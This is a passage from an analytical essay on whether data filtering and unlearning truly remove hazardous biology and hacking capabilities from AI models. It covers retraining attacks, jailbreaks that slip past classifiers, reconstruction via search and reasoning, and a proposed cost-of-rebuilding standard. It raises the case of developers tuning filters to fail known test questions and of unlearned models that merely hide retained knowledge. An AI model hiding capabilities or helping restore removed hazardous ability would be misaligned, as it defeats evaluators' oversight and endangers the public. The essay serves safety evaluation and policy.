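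Another difference that seems just as important is that the model already knew a lot about Paris and only had to work out that City 50337 was another name for it. A model that has never read about a dangerous technique has no such concept to match the hints to. Some of the function experiments come closer to learning something new, because models could identify rules such as "add 883" that they would rarely have seen before. But arithmetic is unusually regular, and one simple rule explains every example.

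GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. They suggest that the ability may improve with scale, but caution that the two models may differ in other ways. Both models are now old, and Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments offer a hint about newer ones, though not about induction as such. Reading names from Gemma's internal layers increased the number of valid supporting chains by 66% compared with using its answers alone. A model can therefore hold useful links between facts that an evaluator wouldn't find by asking it questions.

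### Biological models with a gap in their training

Some biological models provide a cleaner test because their developers trained them from scratch without certain classes of sequence that might help someone cause harm. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences much as language models learn from text.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained matching models of several sizes with and without such a class in the training data. The filtered models did worse on the withheld class, while their performance on everything else barely changed, and the difference tended to grow with model size. If the benign sequences had been enough to rebuild the missing ability, the two versions would have scored about the same on that class.

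The filtered models still learned something about the class they had never seen. On one prediction task, the filtered models' performance on the withheld class improved 36% as much from the smallest model to the largest as the unfiltered models' did (margin of error 13% to 60%). That improvement must have come from the remaining data, which in this version of the filter still included some close relatives of the removed sequences. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect an incomplete filter more than general biological knowledge. This is probably the most direct evidence of reconstruction so far, though the reconstruction was only partial.

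Maiwald and colleagues then found that a modest amount of retraining on the removed material restored almost all of the filtered models' lost performance. Because the models relearned the ability from the removed material itself, this is good evidence of how long the safeguard would last in an open-weight model, but not of whether the model could have recovered the ability from benign data.

An earlier study tested something between relearning and reconstruction. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, retrained a filtered model on close relatives of certain withheld sequences and then tested it on the withheld sequences themselves. The model quickly regained the missing ability. When it was retrained only on more distant relatives, it recovered much less, and in one case almost nothing.

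They also found that, before any retraining, a simple linear classifier could read some of the supposedly missing information from the filtered model's internal layers. On some tasks it did about as well as it did on a comparable model trained without the filter. The classifier had learned from labelled examples of the withheld material, so not all of the information came from the filtered model. Still, the filter had clearly not kept all of it out of the model.

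The two studies suggest that a model can recover much more of what was removed when the remaining training data is closely related to it. A narrow filter leaves much of that closely related material in place. The same is true of proxies for race, where a bank that deletes postcode but keeps the customer's nearest branch has removed little of the information about race. The models in these studies don't plan or reason in words, so we can't learn from them how far a general-purpose AI model could get by thinking about what is missing.

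### The dispute over filtering

In the first half of 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and took no part in the biology study above, explained on X why the company had decided not to rely on filtering to prevent misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that if a model really knew little about a dangerous subject, neither jailbreaks nor stolen parameters would matter much. But removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science.

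Jerry Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but this did not give it enough assurance. The company preferred classifiers that screen conversations, because it can update them quickly when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Wei left open the possibility that filtering makes more sense in areas with little beneficial use, such as papers on how to keep AI systems under control.

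In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, O'Brien welcomed the account but said that the field needs more public evidence before changing its mind either way. O'Brien helped write *Deep Ignorance*, the study that reported strong results from filtering. Several of O'Brien's questions bear directly on reconstruction. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned terms or a more careful multi-stage filter, whether it tested the models with textbook questions or realistic expert-designed tasks, and whether it ran the experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded documents with related harmless ones. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to benign knowledge.

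Jerry Wei's statement may not be a reversal of the positive study that Chen and colleagues published at the same company in August 2025, though it sounds like one. The small drop they measured is compatible with a "relatively small" effect on a much stronger model.

The two sides may also be using different standards. According to another participant in the thread, Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related material for its model Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the level of risk at which the company requires stronger safeguards, but could not conclude that it had succeeded. Staying below that level is hard for a very capable model with search tools. *Deep Ignorance* mainly tested whether a much smaller model could answer questions about the missing subject. A filter could easily pass that test without keeping a more capable model below Anthropic's risk level.

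O'Brien thinks developers could avoid much of the trade-off with two models. Nearly everyone would use the filtered model, and only registered scientists could use a second copy trained further on the removed material. GRAM's removable compartments would serve the same purpose. Neither arrangement prevents the public version from rebuilding the removed material from benign knowledge.

Another participant objected that even a perfect filter might be pointless, because a model with web search could look up the dangerous information missing from its parameters. The developer would therefore need to monitor the model's use or train it not to help, and if those measures worked, the filter would be unnecessary. This is a reasonable argument about a hosted model with excellent monitoring. But monitoring can fail, as Anthropic's classifier gap showed, so a filter is still useful as a backup.

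The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody can monitor a copy running on someone else's computer. O'Brien argues that developers can debate the merits of filtering for closed models only because those models have other safeguards. Open-weight models have few alternatives to filtering.

At least one large open-weight developer appears to have drawn the same conclusion. A later comment in O'Brien's thread cites a news report that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had limited a new model's hacking ability, partly through data filtering, according to the company. The commenter thought the results on Moonshot's private tests looked weak and that one could plausibly accuse the company of advertising a safeguard that did little. Without published details, outsiders can't tell how much the filter removed, let alone how much the model could rebuild.

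Both sides could be right about the models they have in mind. Jerry Wei had access to much stronger models than any in the published studies, but outsiders can't check the result. O'Brien's evidence is public, but it comes from a model far less able to fill gaps by reasoning. When narrow filtering has little effect, the model may be inferring the missing facts, or the filter may have missed some of the documents that state them. Neither side has published a test that distinguishes these explanations.

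### Do better reasoning and web search make rebuilding easier?

Most of the experiments above used models that were small or are now old. The strongest models of late 2026 can work on a problem for hours, write and run their own code, and search the web. GPT-3.5's failure to infer something is therefore poor evidence that current models can't.

A larger model doesn't automatically overcome a gap in its training. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger language models, and Maiwald and colleagues found much the same in protein models. But these results concern the difference between a filtered model and an unfiltered one, which can grow even while the filtered model improves, as happened with the protein models. A safety case needs to show that the filtered model stays below some fixed level of danger, and a growing difference doesn't establish that. Both studies also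 used models with at most 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

A model's reasoning ability could matter more than its size. One argument in the LessWrong discussions is that people discovered every existing dangerous technology once, so a sufficiently intelligent model could in principle rediscover it. That is true, but those discoveries took years of laboratory work and many failures. Some of the missing facts are measurements, which a model can't obtain by reasoning alone.

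Small improvements in reasoning can still have large effects on a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps that the model no longer knows, and that it works out each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then gets all ten right with probability

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If its chance on each step rises to 0.95, its chance on the whole task rises to about 0.60. Now suppose instead that the chance on each step stays at 0.8 but the model can check its answer and try up to three times. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, and the whole task with probability

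0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

Being able to check an answer can therefore help more than guessing better. This makes reconstruction more worrying for hacking than for biological weapons. A model that can run code quickly gets feedback on whether a program works as intended. Checking a guess about biology may take someone with the right skills weeks of laboratory work, and it is often unclear from a failed experiment which step was wrong. The ten-step example is invented, and real steps are rarely independent, but the contrast between quick and slow feedback should hold more generally.

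A model that finds the answer through web search hasn't reconstructed anything, but for a hosted model, searching may be easier than reconstructing. A training-data filter removes text that the developer was able to collect, and much of that text is probably still on the public web. The developer can screen the search results, but filtering was supposed to make that kind of monitoring less necessary. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to their own search tool, and the developer can't screen those results.

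Search can also make reconstruction easier even when it doesn't supply the whole answer. If a model finds seven of the ten missing steps online and has to work out the other three itself, its chance of success in the first version of the example rises from 11% to 51%. A developer who tests reasoning and search separately could find that neither is enough and still release a model that succeeds by combining them.

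Even a determined user might not succeed. A model that knows little about a subject may not know what to search for, or which of two conflicting sources to believe. It would also have to assemble a long procedure from scattered documents of uneven quality, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* only had to read a short passage. Current models are better at such work than the ones in that study, though. A developer who relies on removal should therefore test the filtered model with search and extended reasoning switched on, using the strongest version that users could get, and repeat the test whenever the tools around the model improve.

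## Which tests from discrimination law carry over to claims of removal?

Testing a filtered model with search and extended reasoning can show what it can still do. The developer then has to decide how much remaining ability is compatible with saying that a capability is gone. Courts have faced a similar question about lenders that delete race from their data but keep postcode. The courts' tests of effects and of less harmful alternatives seem useful for AI, while their tests of intent and closeness of fit help less. This comparison and the cost-based standard drawn from it are the author's own reasoning.

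| Legal test | Question for a lender that deleted race | Question for a developer that removed a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did anyone keep postcode in order to exclude Black applicants? | Did anyone choose what to keep in order to preserve the capability, or to make it look absent? |
| Closeness of fit | How nearly does postcode match race? | How nearly does the retained material match the dangerous material? |
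| Effects | Does the model refuse one group much more often, without adequate justification? | What can people still do with the model? |
| Less harmful alternative | Would another model predict repayment as well with a smaller gap? | Would another method keep the model as useful and make the capability harder to rebuild? |

### Intent and closeness of fit

Almost any developer would pass an intent test. A company that keeps virology in its training data because vaccine researchers need it does so, in the terms of *Feeney*, in spite of the danger. The person who intends harm is a user the developer has probably never met, so the developer's motives are poor evidence of how dangerous the model is.

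A developer's motives matter more when someone has to judge the claim itself. For example, a developer might learn which public questions evaluators use and adjust its filter until the model fails them, while leaving closely related material in place. Evidence of this would be a good reason to disregard the score. But an honest developer's claim about what its model retains can be just as wrong.

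Closeness of fit has a direct counterpart in the design of filters. The first stage of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* flags any document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A term stayed on the list only if hazardous papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. Let S stand for a hazardous document and P for a flagged one. The two measures of fit are then roughly

Pr(P | S) ≈ 0.98

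Pr(S | P) ≈ 0.11

The first figure comes from a set of labelled test documents. The second is calculated from another language model's labels for about 75,000 flagged web documents, about 8,500 of which it classified as hazardous. The list rarely misses a hazardous document, but nearly nine in ten of the web documents it flags are harmless.

A court would probably call such a rule badly over-inclusive. For safety, over-inclusion matters only to the extent that the removed text was useful. A more serious problem is that a document, such as a school chemistry text, can contribute to a capability without resembling the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their own labels mark text containing the unwanted knowledge and can miss text that merely helps a model acquire it. Closeness to the dangerous subject is therefore a sensible guide to what to remove first, but it is poor evidence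 that the remaining text is safe.

### Effects

Under an effects test, the developer would have to measure what people can do with the finished model, regardless of what the filter removed. For an open-weight model, that includes people who retrain it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes testing after hostile retraining as a crucial step before release. It also lists audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques. These rankings are the researchers' best guesses.

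In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant's policy had caused the disparity. A removal claim needs similar proof that the removal caused the low score, and did so without simply breaking the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of a Llama model that had been through unlearning. The version treated with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations, regained about 27 percentage points on hazardous questions. Some other versions regained very little, but only because unlearning had already badly damaged their general behaviour. A developer who reported only the small recovery could make such a model look secure.

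Sometimes there is no unfiltered version of a model to compare it with. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data, and later retraining on those genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. The improvement therefore doesn't show how much the filter had reduced those abilities.

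The second step of the effects test, business necessity, carries over less well. Vaccine research may be a good reason to release a model with knowledge of virology, but it isn't evidence that the capability is gone, and it doesn't reduce the risk.

### Less harmful alternatives

The third step, the search for a less harmful alternative, carries over best, because comparing two methods doesn't require anyone to prove that a capability is absent. Published research already contains such comparisons. *Deep Ignorance* used its word list throughout the main part of training and then tried different filters in a shorter final stage:

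| Filter in the final stage | Hazardous questions (average of two tests) | General tests (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter in either stage | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then a classifier | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Adding the classifier lowers removal by half a point and raises general ability by more than two points. A developer who used the cruder filter might find that choice hard to defend. However, most of the gain came from a single reading test, so another training run might not reproduce it.

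Other alternatives make a capability harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically made them worse at predicting medical text during training. To bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. If the result holds for those subjects and for much larger models, a developer who only filters will have passed over a better option.

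It would be unfair to fault a developer for leaving out a method that sounded sensible but hadn't been shown to work. For example, *Deep Ignorance* also tested training models on false statements about hazardous biology, with the expectation that this would make the true facts harder to learn later. Relearning became slightly slower on one kind of test, but the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

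A developer can also change how it releases the model. The UK AI Security Institute lists releasing in stages, checking who the customers are, and keeping the parameters of high-risk systems private. Outside researchers would lose the ability to study and adapt a very capable model if its parameters were private, though keeping them private may be the obvious choice.

In court, the person suing usually has to propose the alternative. That would be a bad rule for claims of removal, because few outsiders could afford to retrain a leading model to show that a better filter existed. Even the fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* were produced under a $476,000 computing contract. It would make more sense for developers to report which alternatives they tried and why they rejected them.

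### Where the comparison breaks down

A lender's model can often predict an applicant's group from a few correlated facts, and each independent clue helps. In the earlier example, 25 clues that were each right 70% of the time identified the group 98% of the time. A capability, however, may need many steps, and one missing step can ruin the attempt. If a model gets each of 25 steps right 70% of the time, it completes the task about once in 7,500 attempts. This difference favours a developer trying to remove a capability, although a model that can check each step and try again succeeds far more often.

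Claims of removal are harder to test when someone who wants a weapon keeps looking for ways to restore the capability. Lending cases lack this problem, because nobody is trying to make a lender's model find worse proxies than those it learns from its training data. Suppose there are 100 independent methods of restoring a capability, each with a 2% chance of working. A tester who tries ten of them has an 82% chance of seeing all ten fail, yet the chance that at least one of the 100 works is 87%. The old voting cases may be a better guide to misuse than the lending cases, because Oklahoma's legislature also searched for a way around a restriction, the Fifteenth Amendment.

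Courts also measure discrimination in rates, whereas a safety measure may be a failure if it allows even one catastrophe. Suppose removal cuts the chance that a serious attempt succeeds from 1% to 0.1%. If ten people try, the chance of at least one success falls from about 10% to 1%. If a thousand try, it falls from near certainty to 63%. The same 90% reduction is excellent against ten attempts but inadequate against a thousand, so a removal claim means little without some idea of how many people might try.

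Finally, excluding race can matter even when it changes no decision. An applicant may reasonably object to a bank that sorts people by race, even if she gets her loan. Hellman's view can explain this objection, because on her view using race is especially likely to demean people. Storing virology information in a model demeans nobody, so removing it is worth little unless doing so reduces the risk.

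Acceptable excuses also differ between discrimination law and AI safety. A landlord who turns away Black tenants can't defend himself by saying that the landlord next door would do the same, but safety researchers take seriously an AI developer's argument that its model adds little danger because other models already offer the same help.

### A standard based on the cost of rebuilding

Hellman's more general idea, that a proxy is whatever people should treat as the forbidden thing for the purpose at hand, still applies despite these differences. The purpose of removing a dangerous capability is to prevent harm, so retained knowledge should count as the capability itself when it makes the capability easy enough to rebuild.

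Let R be the lowest cost of rebuilding the capability with the model's help, M the most that a particular misuser can spend, and E the lowest cost of getting the capability elsewhere. Cost includes time, skill and the risk of getting caught as well as money. Retained knowledge counts if it is the reason that

R ≤ M or R < E

| | R is within the misuser's means | R is beyond the misuser's means |
|---|---|---|
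| **R is below the cost elsewhere** | The capability remains, and the model is the cheapest way to get it | This misuser can't afford it yet, but the model has lowered the barrier |
| **R is at or above the cost elsewhere** | The capability remains, but a misuser may have no reason to use the model | Removal works against this misuser |

The first condition is about whether the developer can say the capability is gone, and the second is about whether releasing the model makes the world more dangerous.

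Security engineers rate safes by how long a burglar with given tools would need to open them. Siddiqui and colleagues reply similarly to the objection that perfect removal is impossible. They argue that making a capability harder to elicit is a worthwhile goal in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

Some research already provides parts of R. In *Deep Ignorance*, the longest retraining attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, or 34 chip-hours, compared with roughly 15,600 to train the model. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, the attack would cost about $170. It did not fully restore the missing knowledge, but anyone who can afford an attack of that size can probably afford one ten times longer. If good training text is the main obstacle, as the paper predicts, doubling the number of training steps a model can withstand will barely change R, but making the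 right text hard to obtain could change it a lot.

M and E depend on who the misuser is. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the effects of holding back open-weight releases, recommends that release committees consider the substitutes available to each kind of actor. A state laboratory may not need the model at all, while a lone novice may have no other source of help. A developer should therefore say which misusers its claim covers.

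OpenAI did something like this for gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), one example of OpenAI's "High" risk level is a model that gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology troubleshooting, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. This suggests that such help was not much easier to get from gpt-oss than from the alternatives. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models with the same score can differ in how easy they are to run or retrain.

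### Objections to the standard

The most serious objection is that rebuilding gets cheaper as models improve. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less retraining to regain a removed subject, relative to the computing that went into their original training. Better search tools can also lower R without anyone changing the model. If R starts at k times the misuser's means and halves every h years, the removal lasts

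h × log₂ k years

Suppose filtering alone leaves R equal to the most a misuser can spend, and R is proportional to the amount of retraining text needed. The twentyfold increase that Glarou and Jaggi measured would then keep R out of the misuser's reach until the cost had halved 4.3 times. That would take a little over four years if the cost halves every year, and about two if it halves every six months.

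The objection is correct, but it mainly shows that a removal claim needs a date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing again after any material change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or how the developer releases it. If a later test gives a bad result, the developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so R needs to start far enough above M to stay above it for as long as anyone is likely to misuse the model.

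Another objection is that each new release can lower the cost elsewhere for the next developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each one seems acceptable. For example, if ten developers in turn each make a capability 10% cheaper and call the change negligible, its cost falls by 65% overall. Measuring E against a fixed baseline, such as the cost without any open-weight AI model, would keep earlier releases from lowering it. Many developers would first have to start measuring a baseline, since most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

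One might also object that the standard covers far too much. A model's ability to read makes nearly everything easier, so it would count, just as income would count as a proxy for race on the historical account. But the standard only requires a developer to stop saying that the capability is gone and to argue for safety in some other way. The developer doesn't have to delete whatever counts. Clymer and colleagues already hold that erasing knowledge can't justify safety without other arguments.

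In practice, nobody knows R. If testers restore a capability for $5,000, R is at most $5,000. If they spend $5,000 and fail, R could still be below that, because they may have missed a cheaper method. Failed attacks therefore support a removal claim only gradually, and one successful attack can refute it. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its own attacks have this limit. Developers should report what the testers tried and how much they spent, because a single estimate of R would look more exact than it is.

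### A removal claim, tested and rewritten

Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model with the statement "We have removed hazardous virology capabilities." The developer trained the model on ordinary data and then used an unlearning method. For comparison, it trained a second model from scratch without the hazardous documents.

The invented test has 2,000 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The developer first discarded questions that a model could answer from the options alone. On the real WMDP biology questions, *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, and that three language models could all answer 32% of the questions from the options alone.

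| Test | Original model | Unlearned model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 70% | 26% | 31% |
| With reference documents | 90% | 48% | 86% |
| After retraining on half the facts, tested on the other half | 71% | 62% | 32% |
| Retraining and reference documents together | 90% | 85% | 86% |

When given the questions alone, the unlearned model does about as well as guessing. It would do so if the information were gone, but also if it still held the information and couldn't produce it, so the score only weakly supports a claim of information removal. A claim of input removal would be false, because this model was trained on the documents.

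A lower score is not always better, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the specified data. Here the retrained comparison model scores 31%, presumably by inferring some answers from ordinary biology. The unlearned model scores 26%, and chance would not easily explain the gap, which suggests interference with the unlearned model's answers.

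When given reference documents, the comparison model scores 86%, so it lacks the facts but can use them. That rules out ability removal. The unlearned model scores only 48%, which is some evidence of reduced ability for people who can only write prompts. It is also another sign of interference, since a model that only lacked the facts could have read the answers in the documents.

**After retraining.** The developer used the method of Deeb and Roger. The unlearned model recovered facts that the retraining never mentioned, so they must still have been in its parameters. The comparison model hardly improved. Taking its score as the baseline, the unlearned model kept about three-quarters of the advantage that the hazardous documents had given the original:

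(62 − 32) ÷ (71 − 32) ≈ 0.77

This is strong evidence that unlearning did not remove the information from the unlearned model. It is also fairly good evidence, though not proof, that the comparison model lacks the tested facts.

**Both together.** The two models score almost the same as the original. Neither result supports a claim that the ability was removed from an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain such a model and give it documents.

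Now suppose the retraining cost $2,300, including the text, and the developer is worried about misusers who can spend $10,000. They could easily afford to recover the facts from the unlearned model. With the comparison model, their cheapest option is to supply documents, so the cost depends on how hard those documents are to find. *Deep Ignorance* notes that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. That seems right for an expert. A novice might not understand the documents without the model's help, and a multiple-choice test can't measure how much that help would matter. The developer would need a trial with novices, using a safe task of similar difficulty.

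Even a perfect match with the comparison model would not prove that the released model is safe. If a model trained without the hazardous documents could rebuild the capability from benign knowledge, an unlearned model that did the same would still meet the definition Yoon, Jun and No propose. The comparison shows whether the documents still influence the model, but not what people can do with it.

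An accurate version of the claim would be longer and less impressive:

> In December 2026, after unlearning, this model scored 26% on 2,000 four-option questions about hazardous virology, where guessing gives 25%. When given documents containing the answers, it scored 48%. After $2,300 of retraining on half the facts, it scored 62% on the other half, compared with 32% for a model that never saw the hazardous documents. Much of the information therefore remains in the model. With both retraining and documents, it scored 85%. We did not test longer tasks or web search, and we do not claim to have removed the capability.

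For the comparison model, the developer could say more. It could claim input removal, apart from any documents that the filter missed, and report that retraining on half the facts did not bring back the rest. It would still have to disclose the 86% score with documents. If the two models are about equally useful, the developer should also explain why it isn't releasing the comparison model instead of the unlearned one.
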